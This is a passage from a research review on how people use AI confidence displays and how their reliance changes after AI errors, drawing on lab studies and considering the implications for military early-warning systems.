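The harmful response was to keep a wrong first answer when the AI was right, or to abandon a right one when the AI was wrong. A ratio above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. Among the four combinations in the table, only right AI answers labelled "slightly confident" had a ratio above 1. Right answers with the middle label, which the table leaves out, had a ratio of 1.44. Participants with a right first answer usually kept it even when a "highly confident" AI contradicted them, although they gave it up more often than when the AI was "slightly confident".

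The results can be explained by people following the AI's confidence labels, which is simpler than Fregosi and colleagues' suggestion that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not fit its answers. A right answer was miscalibrated if it was labelled "slightly confident", and a wrong answer if it was labelled "highly confident". Someone who gives more weight to highly confident advice will therefore do better on the calibrated outputs without sensing anything about calibration. Calibrated and miscalibrated outputs were almost equal in number (eight of one and seven of the other), so the labels were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but people used them anyway.

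The size of the effect is less certain than the published interval of 18 to 23 points suggests. Fifteen puzzles covered the four combinations in the table, an average of fewer than four per combination, and everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. If the AI's corrections were easier to recognize on some puzzles, that could account for part of the difference. Randomly assigning the labels to puzzles would solve this problem, but testing more participants would not.

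Fregosi and colleagues had participants rate their decision confidence before and after the advice, but used these ratings only as part of a combined measure of appropriate reliance. They do not report whether a "highly confident" label made people surer of their own answers.

### Overconfidence that people did not notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had already compared whole systems by giving each group of participants an AI with a different confidence level. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent. Participants did ten practice tasks, said whether they thought the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then did 30 more tasks without learning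 the correct answers.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 126 people each time. In the first version, participants got no feedback during practice. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice answer.

| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
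|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without help, people adopted more advice when the stated confidence was higher, although the AI's accuracy was the same. They gained most from the well-calibrated AI, 4.7 points more than from the overconfident one (95 percent interval about 1 to 8 points).

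Only 26 percent of the people with the overconfident AI recognized its overconfidence, and only 29 percent of those with the underconfident AI recognized its underconfidence. Without feedback, they had almost nothing to judge by. Even with feedback, ten tasks are far too few to judge an AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about one time in three. It takes about 140 checked outputs to reliably distinguish an accuracy of 70 percent from one of 80 percent.

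About three quarters of participants identified the problem after the researchers had just told them what it was. Being told led people with the overconfident AI to follow less of its advice, both good and bad, so their accuracy gain hardly changed. They also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy than people who weren't told did, although its accuracy was the same.

The researchers' example of overconfidence may have contributed to this. It described an AI that claims 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average stated confidence of 80 percent would get 60 percent, below the 65 percent that people achieved unaided, and would have had good reason to reject much of its advice. The example can't explain everything, because people who learned that their AI was underconfident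 should then have adopted much more of its advice, and they did not.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues gave people a warning about miscalibration and ten practice tasks. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people could work out the pattern of miscalibration for themselves if they had more feedback. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving dots for one second, then saw which color an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

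The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. They differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy:

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
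| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

After about nine minutes, people who saw an overconfident or underconfident AI judged it as well as those who saw the standard one. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent in the last ten trials.

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple model. It converts the AI's stated confidence into the chance that a person actually gives it of being right:

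log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both move by a fraction of the person's prediction error, the gap between what they expected and what happened. People began with a b of about 0.6, so they treated a stated 50 percent as roughly 65 percent. In the overconfident condition, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. On those averages, they ended up thinking the AI was more likely right than wrong only when its stated confidence was above about 66 percent. The best cutoff was 75 percent, so they had corrected most of the overconfidence.

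Li and Steyvers classified 44 percent of participants in the condition with the reversed pattern as non-learners because their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no higher than 60 percent. In each of the other conditions, the share was below 15 percent. The non-learners' final w was close to zero, so they had stopped using the AI's stated confidence. The people who learned the pattern ended with a w of about −2, meaning that they trusted the AI more when its confidence was low.

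A warning system could develop a partly reversed confidence pattern if an adversary designed decoys to look exactly like what the system was trained to detect. It would be very confident about the decoys and less confident about real targets that were partly hidden. Its operators would need to notice that its most confident outputs were the wrong ones, which people in the experiments found hardest to learn even when they were shown the answer after every trial.

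The experiment made learning easier than it would be in most real settings. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer would have been correct 97 percent of the time, and participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against it. Li and Steyvers measured how well people judged the AI, not how confident they were in those judgments. An early-warning officer would have to learn how the system's confidence relates to its accuracy mostly from exercises, which works only if that relationship is the same in a crisis.

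### How a miscalibrated display can help

In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices who saw overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, while those who saw well-calibrated ones did not. This does not contradict the puzzle study, because "miscalibrated" means different things in the two studies.

In the puzzle study, a miscalibrated output had a label that pointed the wrong way, whereas the blood-cell AI's cautious probabilities pointed the right way but were too close to 50 percent. Halving the log odds of every estimate, for example, would change 94 percent to about 80 percent and 6 percent to about 20 percent, without changing any verdict or the ranking of cells from least to most suspicious. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct distortions of this kind, but nobody could have corrected the puzzle study's labels, which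 had almost no consistent relationship to the right answers.

The two experiments also measured different outcomes: Fregosi and colleagues measured people's accuracy while they could see the AI's advice, and the blood-cell researchers measured people's calibration after the AI was gone. The cautious display helped because the novices had been far too certain. In the group that saw it, a standard measure of over-extremity rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean too much certainty.

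A confidence display that teaches people caution may still be a poor aid to their decisions. In the city-photograph experiment, people adopted less advice from the underconfident AI and gained only about half as much accuracy as people with the well-calibrated one. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes made people more accurate, presumably because they would otherwise have followed it too little. The best number to display may therefore differ between training and a watch. The blood-cell paper proposes keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and openly labeling any version adjusted for teaching.

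### Whether better numbers change what people do

A more accurate probability changes a person's decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold at which they act. Correcting a displayed probability from 90 to 80 percent would change the decision of an officer who raises an alert above 85 percent, but not of one who raises an alert above 50 percent.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found that calibration alone had little effect. They gave 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve loans, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of repayment. Some participants saw a neural network's original probabilities, and others saw calibrated versions. People's actions followed the calibrated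 probabilities about as closely as the original ones, slightly more closely for rain and slightly less for loans. The original networks were already fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 9 points for rain and 6 for loans, which may explain why calibrating them further had little effect.

Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people respond to "90 percent" as though it meant 80, the adjusted system displays 90 when the true chance is 80. In both tasks, people followed the adjusted numbers significantly more closely in their actions than the calibrated ones. Their stated trust did not differ between the two systems.

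The researchers measured the correlation between the displayed probability and people's actions, not whether people cancelled on the right days, so the result does not show that they made better decisions. The adjustment would also be risky in a warning system, where some users may take the number literally. If the system displayed 90 percent for a threat whose real probability was 80 percent, an officer who took the number literally would overestimate the threat.

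### Effort when the AI is confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recorded people's judgments and how hard they worked on them. In the main part of the experiment, 1,501 American adults estimated the probability that each of 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia was true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and could look things up online. The researchers paid them for accuracy, told them the right answer after each statement, and checked beforehand that they understood the AI was calibrated.

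People were right on 73.5 percent of statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3 percent. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, people were right about 62 percent of the time, so they added useful information. But when its estimate was below 33 or above 69 percent, they would have done better by following it.

People can under-use advice because they doubt the adviser or because they overrate their own information. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used a second round of the experiment, in which people judged some statements without the AI's estimates. They found that people gave about the right weight to the AI and too much to their own information. Consistent with this, participants were severely overconfident even with an AI's calibrated probability on the screen. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true, and of those they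 called certainly true, 16 percent were false.

Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 percent chance of being true than when it gave a 50 percent chance, and their use of outside sources fell similarly. Some of this difference may come from the statements themselves, since those that GPT-4o cannot settle may also take people longer to look up. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the whole experiment that accurate AI information reduced effort, although it made people's own information only slightly less precise.

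Working less when the AI is confident makes sense if its confidence is justified. Checking an output that is 95 percent likely to be right will usually confirm it, so the time is better spent on uncertain cases. But if the AI is overconfident, and outputs marked 95 percent are right only 70 percent of the time, people will check least carefully where three outputs in ten are wrong. They will also be less likely to discover the overconfidence, because they will find fewer of the errors.

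A simpler display may be enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version in which the AI could show only three probabilities, 24, 57 or 81 percent, and people were about as accurate with it as with the full range. The best policy overall was to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leave the rest to people, which raised predicted accuracy to 75.1 percent. That policy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which would be unacceptable for a decision to launch missiles.

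### Changing confidence and seeking more evidence

Two studies from other settings suggest that people's confidence in their decisions also depends on how certain the AI says it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. People may also have been right more often when the AI was more certain, so this small difference is not necessarily confidence inflation.

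In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people planning nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with a picture of its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not restore their confidence. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, but the reported statistics imply only about a dozen participants, too few to rule out a real connection. The drop in confidence may be appropriate if people were too confident without the picture, but the study does not show whether they were.

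Whether people look for more evidence may matter most in a crisis, since waiting for another radar pass can be safer than choosing immediately. The best evidence from security professionals concerns estimates by human analysts. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and about 3,000 members of the public. They tested a common fear in intelligence work, that putting a number on a judgment makes it look more scientific than it is. A 2015 US Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum discouraged any use of percentages in the agency's products.

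Decision-makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. An officer who reads "67 percent" from an AI may therefore become more careful, while one who has to enter a personal threat estimate as a number may express more certainty than they would in words.

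This result is compatible with the reduced effort in the fact-checking experiment, because Friedman and colleagues compared numbers with words, while Agarwal and colleagues compared extreme numbers with mid-range ones. An officer could look for more evidence when "67 percent" replaces "likely", but stop looking when "95 percent" replaces "67 percent".

A display that shows only a probability also doesn't tell an officer how much the estimate could change with more data, which matters when deciding whether to wait. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in drawing their conclusions. One AI might reach 67 percent after combining every available sensor, and another might reach it from a single partly blocked radar. A few more minutes of data could change the second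 estimate a lot and the first very little.

### The missing crisis experiment

No published crisis experiment seems to have randomly varied the probability an AI states while keeping everything else the same. In the test scenario, Burga's AI stated the same probability, 67 percent, to everyone who saw it. Kahn and colleagues varied only the description of the source's testing.

Burga's scenario could be adapted to vary the confidence an AI states. Participants would see the same 25 indicators and a randomly chosen probability of 55, 67 or 90 percent. They would then estimate the threat, choose whether to launch and rate their confidence in that choice, and they could ask for more data. Another group could receive the AI's recommendation without a probability. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) used a similar comparison in civilian tasks, showing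 people an AI's prediction either alone or with a picture of its uncertainty and recording their choices and their confidence from 1 to 5.

The nearest military test is *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). In virtual reality, 36 American soldiers used an approaching figure's camouflage pattern to judge whether it was a friend or an enemy. The analysis included 29 of the soldiers. In one block of trials, they saw only a box around the figure. In the others, they also saw a threat estimate from 0 to 100, shown as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed continuously and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers varied whether and how soldiers saw this probability, but not how high it was.

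The displays had little effect on the overall error rate, but they seemed to matter for figures that wore a clear pattern and started far away. With only the box, about 18 percent of the soldiers' "enemy" judgments were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friendly" ones. Gardony and colleagues attribute this gap to a cautious habit from military training and interpret its disappearance under both displays as a sign of greater trust in the AI. But the gap closed because "enemy" judgments became less accurate. With the dots, about 33 percent of them were wrong, while the error rate for "friendly" judgments stayed at about 37 percent. The intervals for the "enemy" error rates are wide, at 6 to 34 percent with the box and 20 to 47 percent with the dots, so the increase may be due to chance. If it is real, soldiers who could see the AI's uncertainty were more likely to be wrong when they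 called someone an enemy. The researchers report no ratings of how sure the soldiers were.

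## Laboratory experiments on reliance after an AI error

When people see an AI make a mistake, they learn about the system as well as that one output. They can lose accuracy afterwards by relying on it too little or by relying on it as much as before. Researchers have studied this in three ways. In some experiments, people watch the AI succeed and fail before they use it, as in Burga's nuclear training. In others, they learn that its advice was wrong after acting on it and suffering a loss. A few researchers give only a general warning that errors occur, as in the Australian cadets' briefing, without saying how often the AI fails or what a failure looks like.

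### An AI that adapts to its user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an AI that changed its behavior as people's trust in it rose and fell. Graduates answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

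Trust predicted how people would treat the next piece of advice that contradicted them. Doctors rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. They accepted 26 percent of wrong ones when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. The AI's accuracy over the last five problems had a correlation of about 0.35 with people's trust ratings, so it accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation.

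The adaptive AI added an explanation supporting its answer when the user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. In a test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, 30 people used the adaptive version and 30 used an ordinary one. At moments of very low or very high trust, accuracy was 68 percent with the adaptive version and 58 percent with the ordinary one. The adaptive version also reduced the share of right answers that people with low trust rejected, from 65 to 44 percent, and the share of wrong answers that people with high trust accepted, from 56 to 42 percent. Explaining every answer worked less well than adapting to trust, and made the doctors less accurate than giving no explanations.

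Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to the versions at random, but the adaptive version may have changed who reported low trust and when, so the moments they compared may not have been alike.

Rejecting the AI's advice was sometimes the better choice. One of the simulated AIs was overconfident and got 64 percent of the science questions right, while people got 67 percent right alone. Its errors were unrelated to which questions people found hard, so when it disagreed with someone, it was right only about 47 percent of the time. People would have done slightly better by always rejecting its answer in those cases than by always accepting it. Yet supporting explanations helped most with this AI. They probably did more than repair trust, perhaps because GPT-4o, which wrote them, could argue better for right answers than for wrong ones.

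An aid that gives extra arguments for its advice when trust is low could do harm if the user has good reason for distrust. For example, an officer who has noticed a fault in a warning system would get extra arguments for believing its next false alarm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later versions could take into account whether the user's trust matches the AI's ability, but the system would then need reliable estimates of both.

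### Errors in a demonstration

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore reacted too weakly to differences in the AI's performance, bidding 18 cents too little when it had failed once and 4 cents too little when it had failed half the time. They may have bid low partly because they doubted their own ability, since they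 had to write the descriptions themselves. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because a system that fails at simple tasks seems less predictable. The bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not measure whether seeing errors changed people's confidence in their own decisions.

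### A warning without an example

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) appears to offer only weak support for giving people a general warning about AI advice. Across four experiments, 131 participants sorted geometric shapes or told real photographs from AI-generated images. They worked alone in one session and with a mock AI in another. Partway through the session with the AI, its advice became much worse for a while. Some participants had read an instruction to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice, and the others had read neutral information.

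The skeptical instruction did not improve performance and, if anything, made it worse. If such a warning leads people to reject more advice, good and bad alike, from an AI that is usually right, they will lose more correct answers than they gain. Trust also rose after the phase of bad advice, whichever instruction people had read, so they either didn't notice the decline in the advice or forgave it.

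Participants rated how certain they were of every decision, with and without the AI. Peters and Scharlau collected these ratings for another purpose and left them out of the analysis. Comparing them with accuracy in the two sessions would directly test for confidence inflation.

### Confidence in the machine and in oneself

The idea that people rely less on machines after seeing them make mistakes owes much to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

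People who had seen the model perform chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform them. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the model was better than the alternative in all five studies and many participants had seen that it was. Choosing their own forecasts cost people little money, since the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

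On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed, at 2.70 and 2.60, so seeing the model err did not make people more confident in themselves. They had good reason to think less of the model, which was off by about 23 percentile points on average, but they failed to consider that their own forecasts were off by about 27.

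*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust over a longer series of questions. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 questions with invented premises, so they had only its stated confidence to go on. For each answer, they judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the outcome. In the control group, the AI's stated confidence was higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Another group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with stated confidence between 70 and 100 percent, then 45 more of the first kind. The control group bet about 7 cents on average, and the other group bet about 5.

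The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet after question 40 | Judgments right after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

People in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment bet on their own judgment, which might be that the AI was wrong. Their bets are therefore closer to decision confidence than to trust in the AI, although the paper treats them as a measure of trust. This makes the experiment one of the few to measure something like confidence together with accuracy after an error. Both fell in the groups that had seen confident errors. After question 40, these groups bet an average of 5.8 cents and were right 86 percent of the time, compared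 with 6.8 cents and 92 percent in the control group. There is no sign of confidence inflation here, although bets cannot measure calibration.

A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. The drop was clearer after five or more errors. People who had seen five still bet less than the control group at least 25 questions after the last error.

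### Early and late errors

Recovery was much faster in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), where 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Recovery may have been faster because this algorithm made only occasional errors, whereas the errors in the betting game came in an unbroken run.

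Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have built up trust are more tolerant of an error. Finding a significant fall only after early errors does not by itself prove that early and late errors have different effects, but a difference would be reasonable. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a system's accuracy. After two right answers, they should expect it to be right 75 percent of the time, and an error on the third case should lower this to 60 percent. After ten right answers, an error should lower it only from 92 to 85 percent. The early loss should not last long, since five more right answers would bring the estimate to 80 percent, higher than before the error.

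In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which it answered incorrectly. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Someone counting right and wrong answers would show roughly this pattern, because each new answer changes a longer record less.

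### Errors that nobody confirms

An officer may suspect that a warning system has made a mistake but never find out whether it did. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that clinicians trusted wrong recommendations much less than correct ones before they saw the right answer, so they could often tell that something was wrong. Over 21 cases, their trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in another. Trust therefore does not necessarily fall with every error, and it seems to depend partly on which cases people see.

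*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after the AI gave advice they would have considered an obvious mistake, meaning that it contradicted a belief they held with near certainty and they barely changed their estimate. On the next task, people changed their estimate 10.7 percent of the time after such advice, compared with 22.0 percent in other cases. The apparent mistake may have made people less willing to change their estimates, but the gap may also arise because people who seldom change their estimates supply most of these cases. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been good advice, since a person can be nearly certain and wrong.

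In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, pharmacists checked whether a bottle contained the right drug. A false alert reduced their trust in the AI more when it came after they had correctly accepted the drug than when they saw the AI's verdict from the start. Asking people to judge first may help them resist wrong advice, but it also seems to make them lose more trust in the system after a false alarm.

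### Explaining the failure

Telling people why an automated aid might err can restore their reliance on it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable versions unless they had learned why it might make mistakes. That explanation increased their trust and reliance. It could also restore reliance on a poor aid, because explaining an aid's errors does not make it more accurate.

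A more recent military simulation shows that the content of the explanation matters. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot through an area with hidden explosives. The partner avoided one explosive, but another went off harmlessly a few meters ahead. The student later heard either that the partner's sensor had been too weak or that the partner had deliberately taken the quickest route.

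Students' ratings of their partner's goodwill fell from 3.8 out of 5 to 3.1 just after the explosion, then returned to 3.8 after the weak-sensor explanation. Ratings of its ability fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and recovered only to 3.0. The incomplete recovery was sensible, since a weak sensor may well miss the next explosive too. When the explanation was that the partner had chosen speed over safety, ratings of its goodwill fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and robot partners. Every student heard an explanation in each mission, so some of the recovery may have been due to time passing.

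*When Robots Say No* (2025) did compare people who received an explanation with people who didn't. Its 38 participants played a game with a robot that broke their trust at one point. By the end, average trust was 7.89, almost its earlier level, among those who received an explanation and 6.21 among the others. In the trivia experiment, by contrast, it made no difference whether people saw confidence scores, read about the system's capabilities or gave feedback. Everyone had one of the three, so all three may have helped equally, or none may have helped.

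None of these studies shows whether an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues that an explanation after an error should clarify the system's limits and the conditions in which it fails, instead of just acknowledging the mistake. A soldier told that a sensor cannot see through wet foliage would know when to distrust its next all-clear, while hearing only that the sensor made an error and has been recalibrated would just encourage the soldier to trust it again.

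### What rejection costs

Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time and a person working alone is right 70 percent of the time. If seeing the aid make one error leads the person to ignore it for the next 100 cases, they can expect to make 30 mistakes, compared with 10 if they followed it.

The habit is even worse over a long period. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time makes its first error on the tenth case, on average. Someone who follows it until it errs, ignores it for 100 cases and then starts again will use it in about 10 of every 110 cases. They will be right about 72 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than without the aid.

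How much weight one error deserves depends on whether the aid might have a fault that will cause more errors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the aid has a fault that makes it right only half the time. One error raises that chance to about 36 percent and lowers the aid's expected accuracy to about 76 percent, which is still better than the person's 70 percent. A second error in a row lowers expected accuracy to about 61 percent, so the person should stop following the aid. They should still keep checking its answers, because two correct ones in a row would bring its expected accuracy back to about 72 percent.

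### When rejecting the aid is right

Rejection makes more sense when an error reveals a fault that will recur. For example, the same aid might always be wrong about research rockets, which make up 10 of every 100 launches, and always right about everything else. A person who follows the aid every time will still be right 90 times in 100, and a person who ignores it will be right 70 times. Someone who can recognize research rockets and overrules the aid only for them will be right about 97 times, if they judge these rockets as well as they judge other launches.

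The betting game contained a partial clue of this kind. About half of the AI's confidently wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 85 percent, a level it never showed when working normally. A player who noticed this could have distrusted only the figures above 85 percent and kept using the rest.

It can also be right to reject an aid that makes fewer mistakes than the person using it, if its mistakes are worse. In the example, the aid makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and the person makes 30. The person does less harm by working alone if the aid's mistakes are on average more than three times as harmful. That might be the case if the aid's mistakes are false alarms that could lead to a launch, while the person's are mostly needless delays.
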